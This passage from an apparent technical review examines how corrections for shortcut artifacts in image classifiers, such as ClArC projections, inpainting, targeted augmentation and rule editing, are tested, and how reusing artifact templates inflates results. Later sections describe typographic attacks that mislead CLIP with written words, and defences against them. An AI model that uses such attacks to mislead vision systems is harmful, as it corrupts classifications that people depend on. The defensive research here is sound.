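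The same artifact also doesn't shift the activations equally in every image. Bareeva and colleagues measured this for the green box in their computer-rendered bird images. In the linear model, every shift from a single template would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the CAV. They found averages of 0.82 for ResNet-18, 0.78 for VGG-16 and 0.86 for EfficientNet-B0. They point out that the box can cover the beak, so the change in activations also reflects a missing beak. The camera position, zoom and lighting also varied between images, so the box didn't always look the same. A shift with a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the CAV keeps about 57% of its length after projection. How much this matters depends on whether the head responds to the part that remains.

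Later layers can also recover an artifact signal that the projection seems to have removed. With K = 2, the projection leaves (e₁ − e₂)/2 for one template and (e₂ − e₁)/2 for the other. These are opposites, and a linear head that uses only the component along c ignores both. But most networks contain units that pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. If one such unit responds to e₁ − e₂ and another to e₂ − e₁, their sum is positive for both templates and zero for a clean image, so the head can detect the artifact again. Bareeva and colleagues warn that suppressing a single direction may not be enough to remove an artifact's influence.

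With K = 1, this can't happen in the model. The projection removes the template's whole shift, so every later layer receives the same input as it would if the image had no template. A test with a single reused template is therefore the most favourable test of a projection.

### Fine-tuning on one pattern of pixels

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, which gives it more ways to cancel a familiar template. Take one template with s² = 1, and suppose a researcher pastes it into images of all classes and trains the head until it has no effect. The weights on c and e₁ must then add up to zero. Many pairs of weights meet this condition:

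| Weight on c | Weight on e₁ | Effect of the reused template | Effect of a new template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| ½ | −½ | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | −1 | 0% | 100% |

A head with the weights in the top row no longer uses the artifact, while one with the weights in the bottom row uses it as much as before and has only learned an exception for one template. The pasted images don't determine which of these solutions the head learns, so the outcome depends on the rest of the training. If the head starts with a weight of 1 on c and 0 on e₁, and gradient descent reduces only the squared effect of the template, it ends with the weights in the middle row, because they are the solution closest to the starting point. The same calculation for K templates gives s²/(K + s²), as for the projection.

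Real training can end up closer to the bottom row. If the training set still contains photographs in which other band-aids predict a mole, keeping the weight on c lowers the training error on those photographs, and the exception on e₁ lowers it on the pasted images. A deep network can learn even more such exceptions, since its early layers can learn to detect a particular wording, typeface or shade of blue. Moving and rotating the template during training rules out an exception tied to one position, but the network can still use the wording and colour.

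Data augmentation adds altered copies of images to the training set, and Lones warns that a model may overfit to the characteristics of those copies. If the test set also contains augmented images, the researcher can't detect this overfitting, so Lones advises against putting augmented data there. An insertion test can't follow that advice literally, because it consists of altered images, but it can use alterations that the network never trained on. Lones offers this as general guidance and doesn't report an experiment on artifacts.

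### Choosing the layer and the strength

Test exemplars can influence the correction through its settings, even if they are never used to compute the CAV or in fine-tuning. Suppose the researcher can adjust the projection to subtract α times the usual amount. In the linear model, the effect left is 1 − α for a reused template and 1 − α/(1 + s²/K) for a new one. With K = 5 and s² = 1, a researcher who tunes α on the reused templates would choose α = 1, which leaves 17% of the effect for new templates. Removing the rest requires α = 1.2, but the researcher would reject that setting as an overcorrection because it leaves −20% of the effect for reused templates.

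Pahde and colleagues tried ten penalty strengths for RR-ClArC, from 10⁵ to 5 × 10⁹, and chose among them using validation images. For VGG-16 with the difference of means, they chose 5 × 10⁷ for band-aids, 10⁹ for rulers and 10⁷ for skin markings. The best strength differed by up to a factor of 100 between artifacts, and it may also differ between styles of one artifact. As with the text in *Reveal to Revise*, using validation images to choose doesn't protect against leakage if they contain the same template as the test images.

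They also report how accuracy on test images with the artifact depends on which of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers they correct. This comparison helps in understanding the method. But if a researcher then picks the best layer and quotes its accuracy as the result, they have used the test images in building the correction.

Trying more settings on the same template increases the gain the best one gets from luck. Ten strengths and 13 layers give 130 combinations. Suppose all of them work equally well on new templates, but their accuracy on any one template varies at random with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the variation is normal and independent, the best of the 130 will score about 8 points above the average, and that advantage will disappear on another template. Neighbouring settings usually behave alike, so the real gain from luck would be smaller. Adding more test photographs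 doesn't remove it, because the variation comes from the template.

### Circular analysis and data leakage

Neuroscientists call the same problem circular analysis. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) define "double dipping" as using the same data to select something and to analyse the selection. They argue that this distorts the results and invalidates statistical tests unless the result is inherently independent of the selection.

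A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, illustrates this with a brain scan. A region responds equally under conditions A and B and not at all under C and D. The analyst defines the region as the places where the response to A exceeds the response to D, then compares A with B in the same data. The comparison shows a significant difference (p < 0.01), although the true difference is zero. The analyst was more likely to select places where noise had raised the response to A, and noise had not raised the response to B in the same places. When the analyst defines the region with independent data, the false difference disappears.

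Choosing a layer or a strength on the test exemplars is a direct case of double dipping, and fitting a CAV to them is closely related. The vector ē depends on which templates the researcher happened to collect, just as the selected brain region depends on the noise in one scan. In both cases the accidental part matches only the data that produced it. But template leakage doesn't require measurement noise. In the linear model with K = 1 and s² = 1, a million photographs of one template would still give 0% for that template and 50% for a new one.

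In machine learning, this problem is usually called data leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) surveyed reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in a total of 329 papers. Princeton University's running list of the same name, last updated in May 2024, gives a total of 648 papers in 30 fields. It includes two dermatology papers with faults such as duplicates shared between the training and test sets.

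Several of Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage have a counterpart here. Pasting the same cut-out in both stages resembles having duplicates across the training and test sets. Choosing settings on the test exemplars resembles selecting features using test data. Sharing styles resembles what they call nonindependence between training and test samples. Their example is a histopathology study that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had different observations of the same patients in both sets, just as both stages here can include different examples of the same make of ruler.

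Unlike ordinary leakage, which makes a model look better at predicting the label than it is, template leakage makes the model look less dependent on an artifact. Keeping the test photographs out of training doesn't prevent template leakage, because the correction is still tested on the artifact images it was built from.

Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception that affects how to interpret the linear model. They don't count nonindependent samples as leakage if the scientific claim is about data with the same dependence. If a clinic uses only two makes of ruler and the researcher built the correction on both, the relevant figure is 1.3%. The 34% figure applies to the broader claim that the network now ignores rulers in general.

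Their case study shows that leakage can affect which method seems best. They examined papers on predicting civil wars, and every paper that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression, a much older method, contained leakage. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better. They add that nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers alone. Readers would likewise be unable to detect leakage in a paper on shortcut correction that doesn't report where its test cut-outs came from.

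### When the inflation is small

The effect left for a new template, s²/(K + s²), is small when the number of templates, K, is large compared with s². Keeping it at or below 5% requires at least 19 × s² templates, which is 19 for s² = 1 and 76 for s² = 4. If most of the variation lies between styles, K is effectively the number of styles.

The formula also gives a small value when the shared part dominates. With s² = 0.1, it gives only 9% even for a single template. In the linear model, if artifacts differ in strength but not in direction, as different amounts of added brightness might, the projection removes them all equally and reuse causes no inflation.

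The cosine similarities that Bareeva and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of s² for real artifacts. In the model, a CAV computed from many templates has a cosine similarity of about 1/√(1 + s²) to the shift from one template. For reflections in VGG-16, the 0.92 mentioned earlier corresponds to an s² of about 0.2. A correction built from five templates would leave about 4% of the effect of a new template. For band-aids and skin markings in ResNet-18, they measured 0.41, which corresponds to an s² of about 5. Five templates would then leave half of the effect, and reducing it to 5% would take nearly 100 templates.

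These estimates could be too high or too low. Differences between photographs also lower the cosine similarity, which raises the estimate. For example, the green box was the same object in every image, but the scene, camera position, zoom and lighting varied, and its cosine similarity of 0.82 in ResNet-18 would suggest an s² of about 0.5. But if the pasted images came from only a few cut-outs, the CAV contains some of their specific features, which raises the cosine similarity and makes the estimate too low. Bareeva and colleagues do not report how many distinct cut-outs they used.

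## Do corrections carry over to edits and artifact styles they were not built from?

The linear model predicts that a correction will work less well on a new artifact style, but only experiments can measure how much less. Experiments can also test the correction on a different edit, for example by pasting artifacts in when it was built from images where they were painted out.

### Painting patches out and pasting them in

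In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) changed the edit in this way for the elliptical coloured patches beside many moles in the ISIC archive. In their dataset, 46% of the 19,298 benign lesions had a patch, and none of the 2,506 malignant lesions did. They trained only the final layers of a pre-trained VGG-16 network to classify lesions as benign or malignant.

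The correction relied on an inpainting network, which fills a hole in an image with plausible pixels. Nauta and colleagues trained it on patch-free images with random elliptical holes near the edge, so it learned to fill the holes with skin. They then used it to paint over every patch in the classifier's training images and trained a second classifier on the edited images. The patch masks came from an earlier study and sometimes left a rim of the patch visible. The network could have used that rim to restore the patch, so they widened the masks before inpainting.

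In one test of both classifiers, they painted the patches out of benign test images and measured specificity, the share of benign lesions classified as benign. In the other, they pasted patches cut from benign images into malignant ones and measured sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions classified as malignant.

| Test | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity on benign images, before and after painting patches out | 0.999 / 0.788 | 0.999 / 0.993 |
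| Sensitivity on malignant images, before and after pasting patches in | 0.886 / 0.191 | 0.839 / 0.512 |

Retraining removed 97% of the loss when measured by painting patches out, but only 53% when measured by pasting them in. A pasted patch still lowered the retrained classifier's sensitivity by 33 percentage points.

The painting test favoured the correction because the same inpainting network produced both the retraining and the test images. In the retraining images, painted-over patches appeared only beside benign lesions, so the classifier could have learned to treat painted skin as a sign of a benign lesion. Nauta and colleagues raise this possibility and find little evidence for it. They painted random ellipses into test images that had never contained a patch, and most predictions hardly changed. Still, sensitivity fell from 0.868 to 0.793 for the retrained classifier and from 0.902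 to 0.870 for the original, and specificity rose about twice as much for the retrained classifier. The retrained classifier may therefore have learned a weak association between painted skin and benign lesions.

Lesions with patches also seem easier to classify. After the patches were removed, the original classifier still recognised 78.8% of these lesions as benign, compared with 53.7% of the benign lesions that had never had a patch. A classifier therefore had less opportunity to fail in the painting test.

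The two tests used different lesions as well as different edits, so the gap between 97% and 53% doesn't measure the effect of the edit alone. The cut-off between benign and malignant doesn't fully explain the gap, because the average change in predicted probability, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, also fell more in the painting test (by 84%, from 0.268 to 0.044) than in the pasting test (by 55%, from 0.462 to 0.206).

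A pasted patch might lower sensitivity by hiding part of the lesion, so Nauta and colleagues removed by hand the images in which a patch overlapped the lesion, leaving 361 of 492 malignant images. To check whether hiding useful skin did the harm, they also painted skin over the area that each patch had covered. The large drops in probability did not occur, so the patches themselves must have caused most of the loss.

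This doesn't prove that the retrained classifier still used the old shortcut. It was retrained on images with the patches removed, so the test patches were unfamiliar to it, and Nauta and colleagues suggest that this made its predictions unreliable. Their explanation is plausible because both classifiers had the same fixed feature layers. A patch therefore produced the same features in both, and retraining could change only how the final layers weighted those features. With no patches in the training images, little pushed those weights towards zero.

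Pasting in a patch lowered the retrained classifier's probability of malignancy in 93.4% of the images. A leftover shortcut could explain this consistency, but so could unfamiliarity with the patches, since they resemble one another and could all shift the classifier's output in the same direction.

One way to separate the two explanations is to paste in a shape that was not in the network's training images for either diagnosis. In *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020) tested a different, uncorrected network with black frames, which are common in skin photographs, and red circles, which did not occur in their data. Pasting in a frame changed the malignancy score by an average of 31 to 32 percentage points, and a red circle changed it by only about 2. Unfamiliarity alone therefore had little effect on that network,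 although a circle may also change fewer pixels than a frame. Nauta and colleagues did not run this control on their retrained classifier.

Under either explanation, a patient with a patch beside a malignant lesion gets the same missed diagnosis. Painting patches out breaks their link with the benign class, but it gives the classifier no examples of how to treat a patch. The painting test can't reveal this gap, which is one reason to exclude results from tests that use the same edit as the correction when comparing corrections.

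### How much the style matters before any correction

Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch pasted the same black frame into every image, at a fixed size and position. This changed the prediction for 197 of 884 lesions from benign to malignant. A later study of several frames shows how much such a count can depend on which frame is used.

In *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022) mainly studied whether images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce new images resembling its training data, make a classifier more biased. For comparison, they trained an EfficientNet-B2 on 30,118 real photographs. They then pasted five frames, five rulers and five examples each of dense, ordinary and short hair, one at a time, into each of 7,530 test images.

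| Artifact | Mean predictions switched | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 129 | 119 | 77 |
| Rulers | 81 | 87 | 29 |
| Dense hair | 109 | 34 | 118 |
| Ordinary hair | 27 | 7 | 26 |
| Short hair | 77 | 99 | 38 |

The median shows that at least three of the five rulers switched 29 predictions or fewer, so the other two must have averaged about 160 to bring the mean up to 81. A researcher with only one ruler could have concluded either that rulers hardly matter or that they are a serious problem. With ordinary hair, the choice would have made little difference.

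Thin frames usually switched predictions from malignant to benign, while large frames usually did the opposite. Suppose a large frame raises the malignancy score by 1 point and a thin frame lowers it by 1. A correction that subtracts 1 point whenever it detects a frame would cancel the effect of the large frame but double the effect of the thin one. This correction would look perfect if it were tested only on large frames. Averaging the change in score over both types can also mislead, because the opposite effects can cancel even when each type of frame switches many predictions.

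Similar differences appear in a commercial product. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a market-approved network trained on more than 150,000 images. They digitally added six scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, the network had a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six bars lowered it to between 0% and 43.9%. With the worst bar, the network classified all 107 moles as malignant. A researcher who tested only one of the other two bars might have concluded that scale bars don't affect the network.

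The effect also depended on the measure. No bar significantly changed sensitivity, and only two significantly reduced the area under the ROC curve for telling melanomas from moles, from 0.953 to 0.848 with one and to 0.520 with the other. At least two other bars therefore caused many false alarms without significantly changing this area. That can happen when a bar raises all the scores by a similar amount, because the lesions stay in the same order while many moles cross the threshold for malignancy. With only 23 melanomas, the study could also have missed a moderate change.

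The effect of a black border on the same network depends on the border's size. In *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, Kommoss, Winkler and colleagues took images of 233 lesions, 173 of them benign, and added small, medium or large dark corners like those left by a dermatoscope's tube. The network performed about as well with small and medium corners as with none. Large corners lowered its specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, or 15 more false alarms. The area under the ROC curve hardly changed, at 0.961 without corners and 0.962 with large ones.

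A small dark corner would therefore be a poor test of a correction to this network, because this artifact style has little effect on the network even without the correction.

The scale bars caused false alarms in Moleanalyzer-Pro, whereas rulers usually switched predictions from malignant to benign in experiments by Mikołajczyk and colleagues. The networks had different training data and the researchers pasted in different rulers, so either difference could explain the contrast. In both cases, a result for "rulers" depends on the particular rulers tested.

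### Separate frames for training and testing

A *held-out style test* is an insertion test that uses only artifact styles that were not used to build or tune the correction. Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023) came close to one in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*. Their correction pastes artifacts into training images of all classes with a probability p that the researcher sets.

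For each dataset, they prepared separate artifacts for training and testing, which they say was "to avoid data leakage". They trained with six types of black frame, randomly scaled and rotated, and tested with five others. They copied rulers from real photographs using masks, but they do not report whether the same make of ruler appeared in both sets. They also trained networks to classify faces as male or female, using 30 masks of glasses for training and eight others for testing, although the description of the experiment gives nine.

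The table shows how many predictions switched when the test artifacts were pasted into every test image, about 7,530 skin images and 11,600 faces. The last column gives the range over the four tested values of p, from 0.25 to 1.

| Artifact | Network | Switched without the correction | Switched with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | DenseNet121 | 1,929 | 50–82 |
| Frames | EfficientNet-B2 | 504 | 187–412 |
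| Frames | Vision transformer | 5,014 | 87–161 |
| Rulers | DenseNet121 | 142 | 77–92 |
| Rulers | EfficientNet-B2 | 173 | 93–171 |
| Rulers | Vision transformer | 189 | 34–290 |
| Glasses | DenseNet121 | 908 | 236–337 |
| Glasses | EfficientNet-B2 | 801 | 237–334 |
| Glasses | Vision transformer | 262 | 145–187 |

The vision transformer's range for frames leaves out p = 0.25, because that row of the published table repeats almost all of EfficientNet's figures and is probably a copying error.

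The correction clearly carried over to new frames in DenseNet. At its best setting, the number of switched predictions fell by a factor of 39, and the F1 score on images with frames rose from 52% to 87%, while F1 on clean images stayed at 88%. EfficientNet improved less. Its switched predictions fell by a factor of 2.7 at best, while its F1 on clean images fell from 87% to 83%. With p = 1, its F1 was 73% both with and without a frame, so the frame had almost no effect, but the network had become worse at recognising lesions.

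These best settings were chosen on the same test frames used to measure the results, so the results are somewhat optimistic. The choice hardly matters for DenseNet, where every setting left between 50 and 82 switched predictions. For EfficientNet, the four settings left an average of 278, well above the best result of 187.

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues did not test the corrected networks on the frames used in training, so we can't tell how much reusing those frames would have inflated the results. If the training frames still switched 180 of EfficientNet's predictions, reusing them in the test would have made almost no difference, and the remaining problem would lie in the correction itself. If they switched only 20, reuse would have hidden most of the remaining problem.

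The results set an upper limit on the inflation, because reused frames can't switch fewer than zero predictions. In DenseNet, the new frames switched 50 predictions (0.7% of the test images), so reuse could have hidden at most 50. For EfficientNet's best setting, the limit is 187 (2.5%). These limits apply to the five test frames, and a frame with a less familiar design could switch more predictions.

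More training exemplars did not guarantee a larger improvement. With 30 masks of glasses, switched predictions fell by a factor of two to four, compared with a factor of 39 for DenseNet with only six black frames. Black frames may resemble one another more than glasses do. Glasses also cover part of the face, so some of the remaining switches may result from the glasses hiding facial features and not from a shortcut.

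In the ruler tests, the correction with p = 0.75 unexpectedly increased the vision transformer's switched predictions from 189 to 290. Pasting in rulers also mostly switched the uncorrected networks' predictions from malignant to benign, which was surprising because rulers appeared with 29% of the malignant lesions and only 21% of the benign ones in a hand-labelled sample of about 4,000 images. The pasted rulers may have looked like makes that are more common beside benign lesions, or they may have hidden signs of malignancy. Either way, counting how often an artifact occurs with each diagnosis was not enough to predict how a particular exemplar would affect the networks' predictions.

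### Rewriting a classifier's rule from one example

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* includes the direct comparison that Targeted Data Augmentation lacks. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) tested their corrections on the texture used to build them and on held-out textures. Most of their experiments concern unfamiliar changes to an object or its surroundings rather than shortcuts, but they also test how far a correction extends.

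Their running example is a classifier that recognises cars but makes mistakes when the wheels are made of wood. An exemplar in their method is a pair of images, one with a normal wheel and a copy in which the wheel looks wooden. At a chosen layer, they record two things:

- the input to the layer at the position of the wooden wheel, which they call the key
- the layer's output at the same position in the original image, which they call the value.

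The edit then changes the layer's weights so that the key produces the value. As a result, later layers receive roughly the signal they would receive for a normal wheel. The edit requires no class label.

A layer has many weights, so there are many ways to fit one exemplar. The method restricts the new weights to

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ.

Here W holds the old weights, d is the main direction of the keys, and C describes how the layer's inputs usually vary. Only the vector Λ remains to be fitted. If the layer is linear, the edit changes its output for an input k by Λ(dᵀC⁻¹k). The term dᵀC⁻¹k measures how much the input resembles the exemplar, giving less weight to directions that are common in ordinary images. An input that scores half as high as the exemplar receives half the change. The edit can therefore help with a different wooden texture, but only to the extent that its activations resemble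 the original's.

Santurkar and colleagues adapted a VGG-16 to vehicles on snowy roads. They took one photograph of a police van, replaced the road by hand with a snow texture, and edited the network to treat the snow as a road. They then tested it on real Flickr photographs of seven other classes, such as fire trucks and school buses, with about 20 photographs for most classes. The edit reduced the error rate, but fine-tuning on the same example did not. Accuracy on 246 other images with snow, taken from ImageNet, fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%, a loss of three images.

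This test changed the edit, the scene and the class of vehicle at once, so the exemplar and the test images had little in common beyond snow. Santurkar and colleagues chose the settings mainly from their experiments on synthetic images, because they had few photographs and holding some out for tuning would have left too few for the test. They also applied the method to a written word that acted as a shortcut, which raises separate questions about printed and handwritten text.

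For a larger test, they used segmentation models to find objects and backgrounds such as wheels, grass and roads in existing datasets. They then used style transfer to redraw these regions with the texture of another image. They used eight styles, including wood, snow, gravel and graffiti, with three source images for each. They made the exemplars with one randomly chosen source image and held out the other two. They built each correction from three or ten exemplars of a single class, such as cars, and tested it on that class and on others. They tuned the settings only on images with the exemplars' texture, so they built and tuned the correction without using the held-out textures.

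Each method's score is the share of errors it corrected, counting only images that the network had classified correctly before the texture changed. If the new texture causes 200 errors and 150 remain after the edit, the score is 25%. The score is negative if a method causes more errors than it corrects. Any setting that lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by more than 0.25% was rejected.

Editing and fine-tuning both corrected errors in the class that supplied the exemplars, including on held-out textures. In other classes, editing with three exemplars often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points, and the improvement extended to held-out textures. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it corrected, and adding exemplars often made this worse.

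A likely reason is that all the fine-tuning exemplars had the same label. If every wooden wheel in the training images belongs to a car, the network can learn to associate wood with cars, which helps it classify cars but makes it worse at classifying scooters and trucks. Testing new textures only on cars wouldn't reveal this shortcut. A correction can carry over to new styles and still fail on new classes, so a test needs to vary both. The same problem could arise in skin images if all the exemplars came from moles.

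When Santurkar and colleagues removed the restriction on the weights, editing corrected far fewer errors. They suggest that the restriction keeps the network from overfitting to the few exemplars. This fits the earlier observation that fine-tuning can teach a network an exception for one template. Editing generally worked better with more exemplars, both on the class that supplied them and on other classes.

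The study is good evidence that a correction built from one texture can work on another. But Santurkar and colleagues show the results for the two sets of textures in charts and don't state the gap between them as a number. The same style-transfer program also produced both sets, so any traces it left in the test images were also in the images used to build the correction. The snow photographs avoid this problem, and the edit worked on them. But that experiment has no matching test with the original synthetic snow, so it doesn't show how much of the edit's effect was lost on real snow.

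### Concept-based corrections since 2025

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares seen and unseen artifact styles after a concept-based correction, such as a ClArC-family method. The closest recent work varies parts of the problem other than the artifact style.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) fine-tunes CAVs that overlap because their concepts often occur together, so that they lie closer to right angles. When projective ClArC used the fine-tuned CAV to correct for a timestamp, the network became more robust to the timestamp and lost less other information than with the original CAV. Both CAVs were for the same kind of artifact. The cleaner one should also help with a timestamp in another typeface, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the effect would remain.

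Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) studied backgrounds rather than artifacts and did not use a CAV. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, they used an image generator to give each training object four new backgrounds. They trained the network to represent the different versions of an object similarly, then trained it further with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the combinations of class and background with the highest loss. They tested the network on unedited images, so it could not succeed merely by recognising the generator's backgrounds.

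On Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the background tends to match the type of bird, the full method raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background to 92.5%, from 70.8% with ordinary training. GroupDRO alone reached 91.6%, so the generated backgrounds added little. On MetaShift, another benchmark with misleading backgrounds, the full method reached 81.7%, against 67.1% for GroupDRO alone. The improvement therefore carried over from generated training images to unaltered test images. Yadav and colleagues did not test on generated backgrounds, so it is unknown how much of the improvement was lost on unaltered images.

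The missing comparison could be made with existing materials. A researcher could fit a CAV to the six training frames from Targeted Data Augmentation, apply projective ClArC or RR-ClArC, and run the insertion test separately with those six frames and with the other five. Since some frames have stronger effects than others, the researcher would also have to repeat the test with both sets on the uncorrected network and compare how much of each set's effect the correction removes.

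## Do fixes built on computer-rendered text work on photographed text?

Written words allow the comparison that is missing for rulers and frames. To classify a photograph, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, converts the photograph and one caption per class, such as "a photo of an apple", into lists of numbers. It picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph. If someone sticks a note with the word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP may label the apple an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The note is an artifact because the task is to name the object, not to read the word.

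Most corrections for this problem use text that software draws onto ordinary images, because a program can produce thousands of examples and record where each word is. Other test sets contain photographs of real objects with handwritten notes. These photographs differ from the rendered images in lettering, paper, lighting and traces of editing, so testing on them shows how much of a correction's effect depends on the rendered text.

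### Photographed notes and rendered words

Most of this work uses three photographed test sets. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau published the Disentangling set in 2022. It contains photographs of everyday objects with words on sticky notes, and papers give its size as either 171 or 180 images. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of 110 photographs made in the same way. Later papers call this set PAINT, after the correction tested on it.

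The largest set is RTA-100, with 1,000 images of objects in 100 classes. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, report writing wrong names on tags, putting the tags on objects and photographing them with an iPhone from 10 cm to 2 m away. They chose the tag colour, pen colour and one of three lettering styles at random.

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes RTA-100 differently, as a mixture of synthetic and real images from ten regular datasets, two typographic attack datasets and other sources. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), from the same group, repeats this description. It closely matches all the test data in Azuma and Matsui's paper, which also used ten ordinary datasets with rendered text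 and the two older photographed sets. The later papers probably confused RTA-100 with that whole collection, so RTA-100 results belong with those on photographed text.

Azuma and Matsui followed the PAINT procedure to render their text. A program picks the name of a wrong class and draws it on an image 224 pixels wide, in one of three fonts and at a size between 20 and 40 points. The letters are in one of eight colours, with a thin outline in another, and the word can appear anywhere it fits. A correction built on these images is therefore based on many words, sizes, colours and positions, but only three fonts. The drawn timestamps in the ClArC experiments probably varied much less.

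### PAINT, Defense-Prefix and COAR-Edit

PAINT changes the network's weights. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of scenes with rendered wrong names, then mixed the original weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

A smaller α preserves more of the original model's abilities. ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, became 41 percentage points more accurate on the 110 photographs, although the fine-tuning images did not include the photographed classes. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1 point. Ilharco and colleagues generally choose α using held-out images from the fine-tuning task and from ImageNet, so the photographs do not influence the correction.

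Defense-Prefix leaves all the weights alone and changes the captions. Azuma and Matsui trained a single vector that acts as an artificial word before the class name, so that "a photo of a dog" has an extra word before "dog". The training loss is

L = L₀ + λL₁,

where L₀ penalises wrong classifications of images with rendered text, and L₁ penalises changes in CLIP's predictions on the original images.

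Azuma and Matsui also trained PAINT on the same rendered images, using a smaller version of CLIP, and tested both corrections on rendered and photographed text.

| Correction | Accuracy, ten datasets with rendered text | Accuracy, three photographed sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| PAINT | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 44.2% | 64.5% |

PAINT was 5.7 points better than Defense-Prefix on rendered text but 9.5 points worse on photographs. A researcher with only the rendered test would have picked PAINT, which works less well on real notes. The linear model predicted that reusing templates could reverse a ranking, and the reversal happened here with new photographs, random positions and eight colours.

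One likely reason is that PAINT fine-tunes the whole image encoder and can learn the look of the rendered letters, while Defense-Prefix learns only one vector on the caption side. But Azuma and Matsui fixed α at 0.35 for the comparison without explaining why, and another value might have narrowed the difference on photographs.

PAINT gains 7.2 points more on rendered text than on photographs, while Defense-Prefix gains 8.1 points less. The rendered datasets include difficult tasks such as identifying aircraft models, where CLIP is right only 19% of the time even without added text, so the smaller gain for Defense-Prefix on rendered text doesn't mean that photographed text is easier to correct. Comparing the two corrections on the same test set avoids this difference in task difficulty.

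Azuma and Matsui report how their design choices affect accuracy on the test sets and mention no separate validation set, so the photographs may have influenced the correction. Placing the vector before the class name and using only one vector worked best on both rendered and photographed text. Rendered accuracy was highest with λ = 2, but they used 3. Choosing λ by rendered accuracy alone would have given 63.2% accuracy on photographs instead of 64.5%. Choosing among these settings on the photographs therefore explains at most 1.3 points of the 17.7-point gain.

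COAR-Edit (2024) instead removed model components that it had identified using rendered text. Accuracy rose 38 points on rendered attacks, from 51% to 89%, and 32 points on photographed ones, from 54% to 86%. The edit corrected 78% of the errors on rendered text and 70% of those on photographs. Most of the effect carried over to photographs, and testing on rendered text overstated it only slightly.

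### Finding the heads that carry text

The newest corrections also remove parts of the network, but they target attention heads. CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer that processes the image patches along with a class token, which collects information from the patches and becomes the image's final representation. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head adds a weighted sum of information from the patches to the class token. If only a few heads carry information about written words to the class token, switching them off should weaken the attack without retraining CLIP.

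To find such heads, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, first put words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches fell on the text. They then tried switching off the heads in order of this score, using ImageNet-100 images with words rendered in three fonts at random positions. They kept a head switched off if this raised accuracy on the images with text. The search stopped when accuracy on clean images fell by 1 point or ten heads in a row brought no improvement. In the smallest model, the search selected 8 of 144 heads.

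Attention alone can mislead, because a head can attend to a word without passing on any information about it. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack*, Liu and colleagues therefore also measured what the head takes from each patch. They drew random directions u in the space of the head's output. For each direction and each patch j, they calculated

Aⱼ(Vⱼ − F),

where Aⱼ is the attention on the patch, Vⱼ is the patch's value along u, and F is the attention-weighted average of those values. The result is positive if more attention to the patch would increase the head's output along u. They set negative results to zero and averaged the rest separately over patches with and without text. The head's score is the text average divided by the sum of the two averages. If the averages are 0.08 for text and 0.02 elsewhere, the score is 0.8.

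Their exemplars were words in various fonts and colours along one border of the image. By default, they selected heads whose scores were more than one standard deviation above their layer's mean. In those heads, they moved all of the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself. Finding the heads took 1,280 images and less than a minute.

In *Label-Free Localization*, Liu and colleagues replaced the random directions with learned ones. They trained a sparse dictionary on the heads' outputs. The dictionary is a set of directions, only a few of which are active for any image. They then selected heads in two ways. The first again used words along the border and compared the effect of text patches with that of other patches.

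The second, the Clarity Score, doesn't require adding text to images. For each learned direction, Liu and colleagues collected the ordinary images that activated it most and computed the average cosine similarity between pairs of those images in CLIP's representation. A direction for mallards scores high because its images look alike, while a direction for text scores low because it activates on product labels, watermarks and book covers that otherwise have little in common. A head with unusually low scores is therefore likely to carry text.

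### Gains on both kinds of text

The table shows the average gain in percentage points over five sizes of CLIP. The photographed average gives the three sets equal weight.

| Correction | Text used to find the heads | Computer-made test text | Three photographed sets | RTA-100 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyslexify | Rendered | +20.1 | +16.9 | +13.5 |
| Random directions | Rendered, along a border | +19.3 | +21.3 | +16.5 |
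| Learned directions, text score | Rendered, along a border | +18.9 | +20.8 | +15.6 |
| Learned directions, Clarity Score | No added text | +17.6 | +22.5 | +14.8 |

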